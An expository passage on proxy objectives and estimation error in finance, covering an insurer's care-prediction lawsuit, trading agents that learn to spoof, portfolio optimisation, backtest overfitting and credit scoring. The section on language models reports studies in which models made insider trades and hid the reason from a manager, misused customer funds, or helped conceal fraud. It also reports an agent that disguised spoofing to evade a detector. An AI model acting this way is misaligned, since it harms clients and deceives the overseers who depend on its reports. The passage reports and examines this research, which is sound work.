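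A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, concerns a prediction of how long a patient will need care. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* was filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The following account of the allegations comes mainly from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurer.

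The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The plaintiffs say that the company used the tool to cut off care that patients still needed. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is correct, managers turned an estimate based on other patients into a target for each new one, regardless of what the patient's own doctor thought.

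UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make all coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, which many reports describe as a 90% error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 99.8%, which is another instance of selective labels. HEALTH CARE un-covered also cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed denials of nursing-home stays ended in approval, and 97% of those that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had processed. Because the two rates are so close, they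 are better evidence about such denials in general than about this tool.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By the autumn of 2026, the court had neither certified a class, which would extend the case to other patients, nor ruled on whether the allegations are true.

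### Trading agents that learn to manipulate prices

Unlike a pricing model, which chooses from a list of prices, a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses a sequence of actions, and the sequence can be harmful even when each action is harmless on its own. In spoofing, for example, a trader who owns shares places large orders to buy more, just below the current price, without wanting them filled. Others see the apparent demand and bid the price up. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the orders.

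In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a program could learn to spoof by itself. He simulated a stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. His agent received a reward equal to its profit, less a small charge for each message to the exchange. One version of the agent could only buy at the market price, sell or wait. Another could also place buy orders below the market price and cancel them. Byrd separately trained a detector to recognise spoofing from sequences of twenty actions, using examples from a spoofing program he had written. The detector gives a score between 0 and 1.

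He then tried two ways of restraining the second agent. In one, a high detector score reduced the agent's reward. In the other, a high score made the agent less likely to choose the suspicious action.

| Agent | Average profit per simulated day | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| All actions, rewarded for profit | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| All actions, detector reduces the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
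| All actions, detector makes suspicious actions less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestrained agent had learned to spoof, although its reward had no term for spoofing. The experiment shows that a plain profit objective is enough to produce spoofing when the opportunity exists. It does not show how often a real trading agent would find spoofing worthwhile, because Byrd had first checked that it would be profitable in this market. The US legal definition of spoofing refers to the intention to cancel, and Byrd notes that an agent that learns to spoof inadvertently might not break the current rule.

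*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled what encourages a learning trader to spoof, but it supplied the manipulative strategies in advance, which made them easier to discover. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) supplied none and used a different mechanism. In its simulated market, every purchase raises the price and every sale lowers it, but a large order has less effect per share than a small one.

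Traders can exploit this. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by 10p, and one for 400 shares moves it by only 20p. A trader buys 100 shares at £10.00, which raises the price to £10.10, and repeats this three times, paying £4,060 in total. The price is now £10.40. The trader sells all 400 shares at once for £4,160 and makes £100 before trading costs. The profit comes entirely from the trader's own effect on the price.

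Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent on a limited number of simulated trades without giving it a model of how prices respond to trading. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct formula for that response but had to estimate its parameters. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent learned to manipulate them and earned more than the conventional method. The conventional method did better in calm markets, and both failed in very volatile ones. The agent had to begin and end with no shares, and prices moved at random apart from the effect of trading, so manipulation was the only way to make an expected profit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such agents can discover manipulation than that they would choose it when honest strategies are also profitable.

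### Language models with a profit goal

Firms usually give large language models, which generate text and can operate software, a goal in the prompt (the instructions the model reads before it acts) rather than a numerical reward. An instruction to protect the firm's profits can leave out part of what the firm wants, just as a formula can.

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the first well-known test in finance. GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated firm that was under pressure to perform. The model was told that the firm did not approve of trading on inside information, and then received an inside tip about a share. It often made the trade, and then hid the real reason when it reported to its manager.

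Claudia Biancotti and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy had trouble repeating the first part of this experiment. A forum post with the same title as their later paper mentions failed attempts about a year earlier and says that the team eventually succeeded. The paper, *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2025), tests a different offence. It is named after Samuel Bankman-Fried, who used customers' deposits at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX to cover losses at his trading firm. The models play the head of a firm that trades seashells and must decide whether to use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. The researchers left out real names and cryptocurrency so that the models would not just repeat what they had read about FTX.

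The prompt states that the money belongs to the customers and that the firm may use it only for their orders, but only a minority of the models behaved ethically in the basic version. Most became more likely to misuse the money when the prompt promised large gains, and less likely when it described strict regulation. Mentioning internal audits, however, made most models less prudent. Biancotti and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the audits as checks on profitability rather than legality.

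*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) disputes what such tests show about a model's intentions. It points out that the prompt in the insider-trading test gave GPT-4 its role and objective, and that changing the instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade. The model may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader, with no aim of its own. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 independently developed a plan to deceive. The objection matters less to a bank, which would also give its model a role and a profit goal, and whose clients would lose the same amount whatever the model intended. Shkolnikov says that the distinction does not make the behaviour harmless.

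A more recent paper, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), tested a larger set of 16 models. It told them to protect a company's profitability and then gave them the chance to help conceal fraud and violence. Twelve complied in at least half the runs, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2 resisted, so a profit goal does not always lead a language model to behave this way. The researchers had developed the scenario in trial runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they first saw a cover-up. Because the scenario was designed to tempt the models, a firm cannot use the results to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work.

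The evidence on whether financial pressure makes models behave worse is mixed. *MemeEconomy* (2026) found that all ten models it tested made harmful choices more often when the scenario described economic desperation, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents running simulated businesses and found no detectable link between falling revenue over three days and misleading messages. The odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 2.45, so the real effect could be large in either direction. The results may differ because models respond more to a description of desperation than to a decline in their own results.

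Wording also matters when the request comes from outside the firm. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a counterparty asked a trading agent to help push the price of silver through clients' stop orders, standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. The agent was more willing to help when the counterparty talked about its losses. In one version, support from a second bank raised participation from 18% to 40%. The framing also halved how often the agent recognised the plan as manipulation.

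### How far constraints and extra objectives help

Engineers naturally respond to these cases by forbidding the harmful actions or adding the missing costs to the objective, and this often works. Byrd's agent could not spoof when it could not place and cancel orders below the market price. UK insurers reduced the loyalty penalty when the FCA banned it. Fairness constraints in lending follow the same approach.

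The two successful constraints both concern things that are easy to observe. An exchange can see whether a program is able to cancel orders, and an insurer can calculate what it would charge a new customer. But removing the extra actions cut the profit of Byrd's agent by more than 99% and ruled out honest uses of those actions as well as spoofing.

Penalising the harm directly would sacrifice less profit than restricting the agent's actions, but it requires a measure of the harm, which is another proxy. Byrd's two restrained agents earned about fifty times as much as the agent that could only buy, sell or wait, and received low scores from the detector. They may have found honest ways to profit, or forms of manipulation that the detector does not recognise. Low scores cannot settle this, because the same detector was used to train and judge them. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent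 only what the detector recognises. The concern is realistic, since *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model learned both to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate market making, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time.

Adding costs to the objective requires deciding how much each one should count. The invented insurer kept its loyalty penalty when the cost was estimated at £140 and dropped it at £160. A 2022 theoretical result by Joar Skalse and colleagues suggests that getting close to the true objective will not always be enough. They call a proxy "hackable" if some change in behaviour can improve it while making the true objective worse. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise the result as showing that most pairs of proxy and true objective are hackable in principle, unless one makes restrictive assumptions. The result is about what is possible,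 so it does not mean that every system will find such a change or that the harm will be large.

Constraints written in words are even less reliable. In *Chat Bankman-Fried?*, most models misused money that they had been told was only for customers' orders. Stricter instructions and threats of punishment reduced misconduct in these tests but did not eliminate it. A firm has more control if its payment software blocks transfers of client money without a valid client order, because the block applies whatever the model writes.

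All these methods depend on someone knowing about the harm beforehand. Millions of people had already overpaid because of loyalty pricing when the FCA started its study, and the ban took effect more than three years later.

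## Optimising on noisy estimates

An optimiser with the right objective can still choose badly because it works from estimates, and the options that look best are disproportionately those whose estimates are too high. This is the noise version of Goodhart's law. It does the most damage when an optimiser compares many options or can bet heavily on small differences between them, and investors face both conditions.

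### Markowitz's formula and two similar funds

In Markowitz's method, known as mean-variance optimisation, the penalty for risk depends on the variance of return. The investor picks the portfolio weights that maximise

expected return − (γ / 2) × variance of return

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The variance of a portfolio depends on each asset's volatility and on the correlations between assets. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the expected returns above the risk-free rate and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. For two funds with equal volatility and correlation ρ, this reduces to

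weight of A : weight of B = (μA − ρμB) : (μB − ρμA)

Suppose both funds have a true expected return of 6% above the risk-free rate, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.9. The two sides of the ratio are equal, so the right split is 50/50. Now suppose the investor estimates the returns as 7% for fund A and 5% for fund B. The ratio becomes 2.5 to −1.3, and dividing by the total of 1.2 gives weights of about 208% and −108%. For every £100 of their own money, the investor sells short £108 of fund B (borrows and sells it, to buy back later) and puts £208 into fund A.

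According to the estimates, this portfolio earns 9.2% a year. It actually earns 6%, the same as the equal split, but its volatility is 24.1% instead of 19.5%. The formula is so sensitive because the correlation is high. Two funds that move together hedge each other, so a bet on the difference between them appears nearly safe. With a correlation of 0.5, the same estimates would give a 75/25 split.

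An error of one percentage point is small for an estimate of expected returns. With 20% annual volatility, the average of ten years of returns has a standard error of 20 / √10, or 6.3 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would require 400 years of data. The gap between the two funds is easier to estimate because they move together, but its standard error after ten years is still 2.8 points. Even if the funds had the same expected return, their ten-year averages would differ by two points or more nearly half the time.

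### Tests against an equal split

In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the main problem with mean-variance optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than equal weighting. He still thought it better than many ad hoc methods because it can account for a client's constraints and use information efficiently.

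Mark Kritzman called the charge of error maximisation hype in a 2006 paper, and Michaud published a reply in 2019. Kritzman argued that swapping one asset for a close substitute changes the weights a lot and the results very little. In the two-fund example, he is right if the investor cannot sell short, because the formula then puts everything into fund A and volatility rises only from 19.5% to 20%. The serious harm comes when the investor can borrow and sell one fund to buy more of the other.

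In the best-known test, reported in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio models with the rule of putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes the procedure. Each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, calculated the weights and recorded the return in the following month.

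No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio, turnover, and the certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. The draft's monthly Sharpe ratios show how much of the theoretical advantage disappeared:

| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
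| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In the international data, the weight on the US index ranged from −105,096% to 32,176%, partly because the last step of the formula divides by a total that can be close to zero. No fund would hold these positions, so the plain formula is easy to beat. The stronger evidence is that the models designed to cope with estimation error didn't consistently win either.

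DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the plain formula needs. If the investor knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, 1/N does better on average whenever the number of months M is below

N / (S*² − S₁²)

Here S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, and S₁ is that of the equally weighted portfolio. With invented values of 0.15 and 0.12 and 25 assets, the result is 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 months (more than 250 years). The paper's calibration to the US market gives about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

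Optimisation can still be useful when it relies only on estimates of risk, which is much easier to estimate than expected returns. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) tests such strategies and finds that, with better volatility models, they often beat the equally weighted (1/N) portfolio.

### Remedies and what they assume

All the common remedies make the optimiser less responsive to differences between estimates, and each adds an assumption. Applied to the two funds with estimates of 7% and 5%, they give:

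| Method | Fund A / fund B | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 208% / −108% | None, but it treats the estimates as exact |
| Shrink each estimate halfway to 6% | 129% / −29% | True returns are close to a common average |
| Ban short selling | 100% / 0% | Large short positions reflect errors |
| Robust optimisation, each estimate wrong by up to one point | 100% / 0% | The true returns lie within that range |
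| Ignore returns and minimise variance | 50% / 50% | Expected returns are equal |

Shrinkage replaces each estimate with a weighted average of itself and a common value. Deciding how far to shrink is difficult. In the 2006 draft, a standard statistical rule moved the estimates between 31% and 66% of the way towards the common value, and the portfolios did only slightly better than with no correction. Investors can shrink covariances too, and Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) find that this improves performance.

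A ban on short selling has the same effect as changing an estimate. The plain formula would allocate nothing to fund B if its estimated return were 0.9 × 7%, or 6.3%, so the ban produces the same portfolio as raising that estimate from 5% to 6.3%. This helps when 5% is too low, but if 5% is accurate, the ban prevents a worthwhile short position.

Robust optimisation picks the portfolio with the best result in the worst case that the investor considers plausible. The investor would then plan for a return of 4% when buying fund B and a cost of 6% when selling it short, and neither trade is worthwhile. The portfolio chosen depends on how wide a range of returns the investor considers plausible. A range of zero gives the same result as the plain formula, while a very wide range leaves the investor in cash or, in versions that must stay invested, close to the portfolio with the lowest variance.

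Even 1/N relies on an assumption, since it is the best mean-variance portfolio only if each asset's expected return is proportional to its covariance with the equal-weighted portfolio. This assumption is easy to overlook because the rule requires no estimates.

### The best of a thousand backtests

Research teams also search over noisy estimates. A team may try hundreds of trading rules on historical data and keep the one with the best backtest. Backtest overfitting occurs when the chosen rule's good results come more from this selection than from any real advantage.

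A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will differ from zero by chance. The average return over T years has a standard error of volatility / √T. The annual ratio divides that average by the volatility, so its standard error is about 1 / √T, or 0.447 over five years.

Now suppose a team tests 1,000 independent strategies, none with any skill. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The best strategy therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of

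3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45

Many investors would be delighted with that figure, but here it is due entirely to luck. Trying fewer strategies helps somewhat, though the best of 100 still averages 1.12 and the best of ten 0.69. Longer tests help more. Over 30 years, the best of 1,000 would average only 0.59, so a search of that size is unlikely to explain the ratio of 1.35 that Gu, Kelly and Xiu found over three decades.

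Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. It compares the winner's measured ratio, SR, with SR₀, the ratio expected from the luckiest of the strategies tried:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

The number of returns is n, and both ratios are per period rather than per year. The term g₃ measures the asymmetry of the returns, and g₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. The function Φ converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1. The denominator lowers this level for strategies with rare large losses, such as selling crash insurance.

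If a strategy with an annual ratio of 2 over 60 months and normally distributed returns was the only one tried, the confidence level is above 99.99%. If it was the best of ten, the level is still about 99.6%, but if it was the best of 1,000, the level falls to 87%, below the usual 95% standard. Only the number of strategies tried differs between these cases. That number isn't in the backtest, so a team that forgets its abandoned attempts will calculate the wrong confidence level. Counting is also hard because fifty small variations on one rule are not fifty independent trials.

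A second method examines how a team selects strategies. It comes from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu. The method divides the history into an even number of blocks, say 16, and uses eight to pick the best strategy and the other eight to rank it against the rest. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the proportion of cases in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other blocks. A figure near 50% means that the team's selection does about as well as picking at random. Like the deflated ratio, the method works only if the team includes the strategies it rejected.

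### Do very large models forecast returns better?

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues for large models, contrary to the usual advice to keep models small to avoid overfitting. It claims to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

Their 2022 slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, describe the experiment. The researchers forecast the monthly return of the US stock market between 1926 and 2020 from 15 variables, such as interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. From these they generated up to 12,000 new inputs, or features, each a random weighted combination of the variables passed through a wave-shaped function. They then fitted a regression to only 12 months of data at a time.

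With 12 features and 12 months, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data perfectly, and it tends to produce erratic forecasts. With thousands of features, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which makes the forecasts less erratic. More features can also approximate an unknown relationship more closely. Kelly and colleagues conclude that an analyst should use as many features as the computer can handle.

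Their largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, nearly twice that of holding the market throughout, and moved out of shares before 14 of 15 recessions. A follow-up paper, *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, reports the same pattern in bonds, commodities, currencies and other assets. Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that uses quantitative models.

By August 2025 at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) makes the most damaging criticism of the 12-month result. It shows that when features greatly outnumber months, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. The weights depend on how closely each month's economic variables resemble today's. Because variables such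 as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys after recent gains, which is a momentum strategy. It also reduces its position when the variables become volatile, because past months then look less like the present, which explains the exits before recessions.

Nagel tested the explanation in two ways. He altered the historical returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from the data should have switched to betting on reversals, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. He also scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their persistence and changes in volatility. The strategy performed almost as well as it had with the original variables. Together, these results are strong evidence that the profits came from how the method weights recent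 months and from the historical accident that momentum was profitable.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, find that the large models fail to beat a forecast equal to the average past return. They attribute the earlier success to the original regression's lack of an intercept, the constant term that would normally capture the average return. Because the features did not average zero, they could stand in for the missing constant. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power vanished.

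They also show that prediction error in very large models falls as features are added even when no feature has any predictive value, so falling error is not evidence of learning. The number of features is also a poor measure of complexity, because a regression with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty on large coefficients behaves like a model with a single parameter, the average.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They separate "nominal" complexity, the number of features, from "effective" complexity, and this distinction is compatible with the point about penalties. Nagel recounts Buncic's finding that the benefit of more features disappears once the forecasts from many random draws of features are averaged. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models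 is itself a complex model.

In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), Chen, Kelly and Malamud derive a lower bound on true predictability from a model's measured performance, because a model trained on limited data can miss a relationship that exists. Their 2026 slides give the example of a firm deciding whether to license a $2 million dataset after a few disappointing tests. The bound is a fair objection to concluding that returns are unpredictable, but it is less useful to an investor, who cannot trade on a relationship that no available model can extract.

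Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two camps. He derives the conditions under which a large random-feature model beats a forecast of zero, which depend on the strength of the signal relative to the noise and on the size of the penalty. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat that forecast however strong the signal is. If the relationship changes after fitting, the model needs a stronger signal to beat it, and a weaker signal does more damage as features are added. With a penalty chosen on this basis, his portfolios did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy.

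The criticisms undermine the claim that a model learned to time the market from 12 months of data. An investor who adopted the model's strategy would be relying on momentum, probably without knowing it. The criticisms do not invalidate the mathematics of large models, and Nagel thinks they apply only in part to choosing among individual shares, where each month supplies thousands of observations.

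### Language models that have already seen the future

A backtest assumes that the strategy uses only information that was public at the time. This is hard to guarantee with language models. Text up to 2025 covers the pandemic, so asking a model trained on it whether to buy airline shares in January 2020 doesn't test forecasting. Researchers call the resulting distortion look-ahead bias. Splitting the price data by date does not remove it, because the model learned the later information in training.

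Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact values of economic indicators from before the end of their training data. Telling the models to ignore later information did not solve the problem. Removing company names was unreliable too, because the models could often identify the company from the remaining details.

The effect of look-ahead bias on trading results varies. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) compared strategies based on original news headlines with strategies based on the same headlines without company names. Removing the names should reduce any profit that comes from the model's memory of later returns, but the strategies without names did better, even during the training period. Glasserman and Lin suggest that general knowledge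 about a company distracts the model from the news itself. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv, Manela and Wu, 2025) trained models only on text available at each date. When used to predict next-day returns from news, these models had Sharpe ratios comparable to that of a much larger model without that restriction. This suggests that the bias is modest for that task, presumably because a single share's daily move is harder to recall than a famous crash.

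The cleanest test uses only dates after the training data end, but its results are noisy when that period is short. After one year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 1 could easily show a loss. By the time a firm has gathered five years of clean results, it will probably have replaced the model several times.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

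All these methods evaluate forecasts by their accuracy or by the money they make, and a forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Discussion* (2022), a set of conference slides on the complexity paper, points out that the market-timing strategies had positive Sharpe ratios even where their R² was very negative. The forecasts were far from the actual returns but right often enough about when to hold more shares.

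For example, a lender has £10,000 to lend to either a bakery or a garage. The bakery's loan would return 6% and the garage's 5%.

| | Bakery | Garage | Sum of squared errors | Borrower chosen | Loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 0.72 | Garage | £100 |
| Model 2 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 10.00 | Bakery | £0 |

Model 1 is much more accurate than Model 2, but it leads the lender to choose the wrong borrower because its small errors reverse the ranking of the two borrowers. Model 2's large errors happen to leave the ranking unchanged.

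In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) propose training a model on the last column of this table. Their loss function is the value of the best decision minus the value of the decision the prediction leads to. This loss is hard to minimise directly because it stays at zero as long as the bakery's predicted return is above the garage's, however accurate either prediction is, and jumps to £100 when the order switches. A training algorithm that makes small adjustments gets no indication of which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a smoother substitute, SPO+, which never falls below the true decision loss and which standard methods can minimise.

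Training a model on the decisions it leads to has been tested on finding the shortest route through a network and on choosing a portfolio. The gains were largest when the model was too simple to represent the real relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and ordinary training minimises the sum of the squared errors. Training on decisions keeps the line accurate where two options are close, even if that means large errors where the choice is obvious.

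Decision-based training can lose this advantage when the model is flexible enough. Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization*, prove that ordinary training followed by optimisation makes better decisions if the model can represent the true relationship and there is enough data. In the Czech loan experiment in *From Prediction to Decision*, setting the threshold well left almost nothing for decision-based training to gain, which also favours the simpler approach for a single yes-or-no choice.

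Training on decisions also builds the costs into the model. When recoveries fell, the hypothetical lender only had to lower its threshold, because its probabilities of default were still valid. A lender whose model had learned from the old costs would have to retrain it.

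## Data shaped by earlier decisions and past conditions

More records reduce sampling noise, but they do not help if they describe the wrong people or the wrong period. A lender that trains a model on past borrowers assumes that those borrowers resemble current applicants, that conditions will stay roughly the same, and that nobody will change their behaviour because of the model.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

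A lender's labels are selective because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem in 2017. A test that uses only approved cases is biased, and adding more such cases does not remove the bias.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare random sample of loans to compare the applicants a lender normally approves with its applicants as a whole. Monedo, a fintech that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have declined. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Among the 39,579 applicants approved in the usual way, 39% had bad loans, compared with 66% in the random sample.

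The gap makes models look better than they are. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from approved borrowers only, they were typically off by about 0.12, several times the gain from replacing logistic regression with boosted trees. In their simulations, the bias shrank as the lender approved more applicants, so a bank that accepts most people faces less of it than Monedo did.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

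Reject inference means estimating how declined applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those approved default. The default rate among all applicants is 6% if none of the 400 declined applicants would have defaulted, and 46% if all of them would have. The lender's records are the same in either case, so choosing a figure from them alone requires an assumption about the 400.

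Each method rests on a different assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several of these methods and tested every model on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender approved the best-scoring 20–40% of applicants.

| Method | Assumption | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | Approved borrowers represent everyone | 0.798 | 23.9% |
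| Label every declined applicant as bad | None of them would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Reweighting: give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble declined applicants | People who look alike on paper are equally likely to default | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling: assign outcomes by score band, with extra defaults for declined applicants | The lender guesses the extra risk correctly | 0.804 | 24.0% |
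| Heckman model: estimate approval and repayment together | The unexplained parts of both follow a particular statistical distribution | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning: label only the clearest declined cases | The confident guesses are mostly right | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Even the last method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, gains less than two AUC points. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential. Crook and Banasik had reached a similar view in 2004. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, they found that the necessary assumption holds only under narrow conditions.

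The reweighting assumption is reasonable if software makes every decision from recorded data. It fails when staff act on information missing from the records, for example by rejecting an applicant over an unrecorded court judgment for debt when the score would have approved them. Reweighting is also difficult if a strict cut-off leaves the lender with no approved borrowers who resemble its riskiest applicants. Boosted trees cannot extrapolate beyond the values in their training records, so Kozodoi and colleagues used logistic regression to label declined applicants and boosted trees only for the final model.

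Statisticians can sometimes correct for unrecorded reasons behind an approval if they have a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that helps to predict repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one among the 13 characteristics that a German bank had recorded for 9,780 applicants. The bank had approved 4,000 of them, of whom 169 defaulted. An analysis that Bücker co-wrote in 2013 had used the number of months at the current address, which had almost no bearing on approval. He now found that it had almost no bearing on repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a usual standard of 10. He could therefore barely tell from the data whether the bank had little skill at spotting good payers or nearly perfect skill. His rough 95% range puts a good payer's odds of approval at between 1.6 and about 630,000 times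 those of a bad payer.

Bücker examined six characteristics in the 2014 records of LendingClub, a US online lender. The records covered 1.8 million applications, but none of the six qualified as a shadow variable either. He reasons that a lender that selects well uses whatever predicts repayment, so any fact that predicts it well enough to serve as a shadow variable has probably already influenced approval.

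Correcting how the model was tested brought larger benefits than correcting how it was trained. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly assigned each declined applicant an outcome, with probabilities based on existing scores, and measured the model on approved and declined applicants together. They repeated this many times. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. In a calculation for a microloan business, using the better estimates to decide how many applicants to approve raised returns by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from better training. The method still depends on the old scores, but in simulations it worked better than ignoring declined applicants even when those scores were very inaccurate.

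### Approving a few declined applicants at random

A lender can replace the assumption with evidence by lending to some of the people it would normally decline. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls this very costly, but the cost depends on how many of these loans the lender makes and to whom.

Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications a year and declines 4,000, whose average default probability is 25%. Lending to these applicants loses £650 per loan on average. Approving a random 2% of them would mean 80 loans and an expected loss of £52,000. The lender would see about 20 defaults, enough to estimate the group's default rate at between roughly 15% and 35%. Approving 5% would raise the expected loss to £130,000 and narrow the range to 19–31%. The lender could lose less by approving only people just above the threshold, since a loan to an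 applicant with a 15% default probability loses only £70 on average, but it would then learn nothing about riskier applicants.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested random approvals on three real datasets and found that approving 2–5% of declined applicants was enough to show how serious the bias was, at what they describe as near-zero cost. The model was most accurate with no random approvals, but the quality of its rejections improved with them, so a manager who judged the trial by accuracy would cancel it. A real lender must also consider the borrowers, because some of those approved at random will take on debts they cannot repay.

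### When conditions change

The lender also assumes that the relationship between an applicant's details and the chance of default will last. At the predicted default rate of 12%, the invented loan earns £104 on average. If the true rate is 15% higher than predicted, the profit disappears, and if it is 30% higher, at 15.6%, the loan loses about £105. The AUC might not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants. The ranking can also get worse, as it did on one dataset in the PaMIR benchmark when a boosted model had to predict later loans from earlier ones.

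The pandemic disrupted the usual link between unemployment and missed payments. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, but government support and payment holidays kept many households up to date. In Federal Reserve figures, the share of credit-card debt at US commercial banks that was at least 30 days overdue fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in the second half of 2021. By mid-2024, after interest rates had risen sharply, it was about 3.2%. A model whose predictions matched the 2021 rate would have predicted about half the 2024 rate for the same borrowers. These are industry averages that also reflect changes in who held cards, so they do not measure the error of any bank's model.

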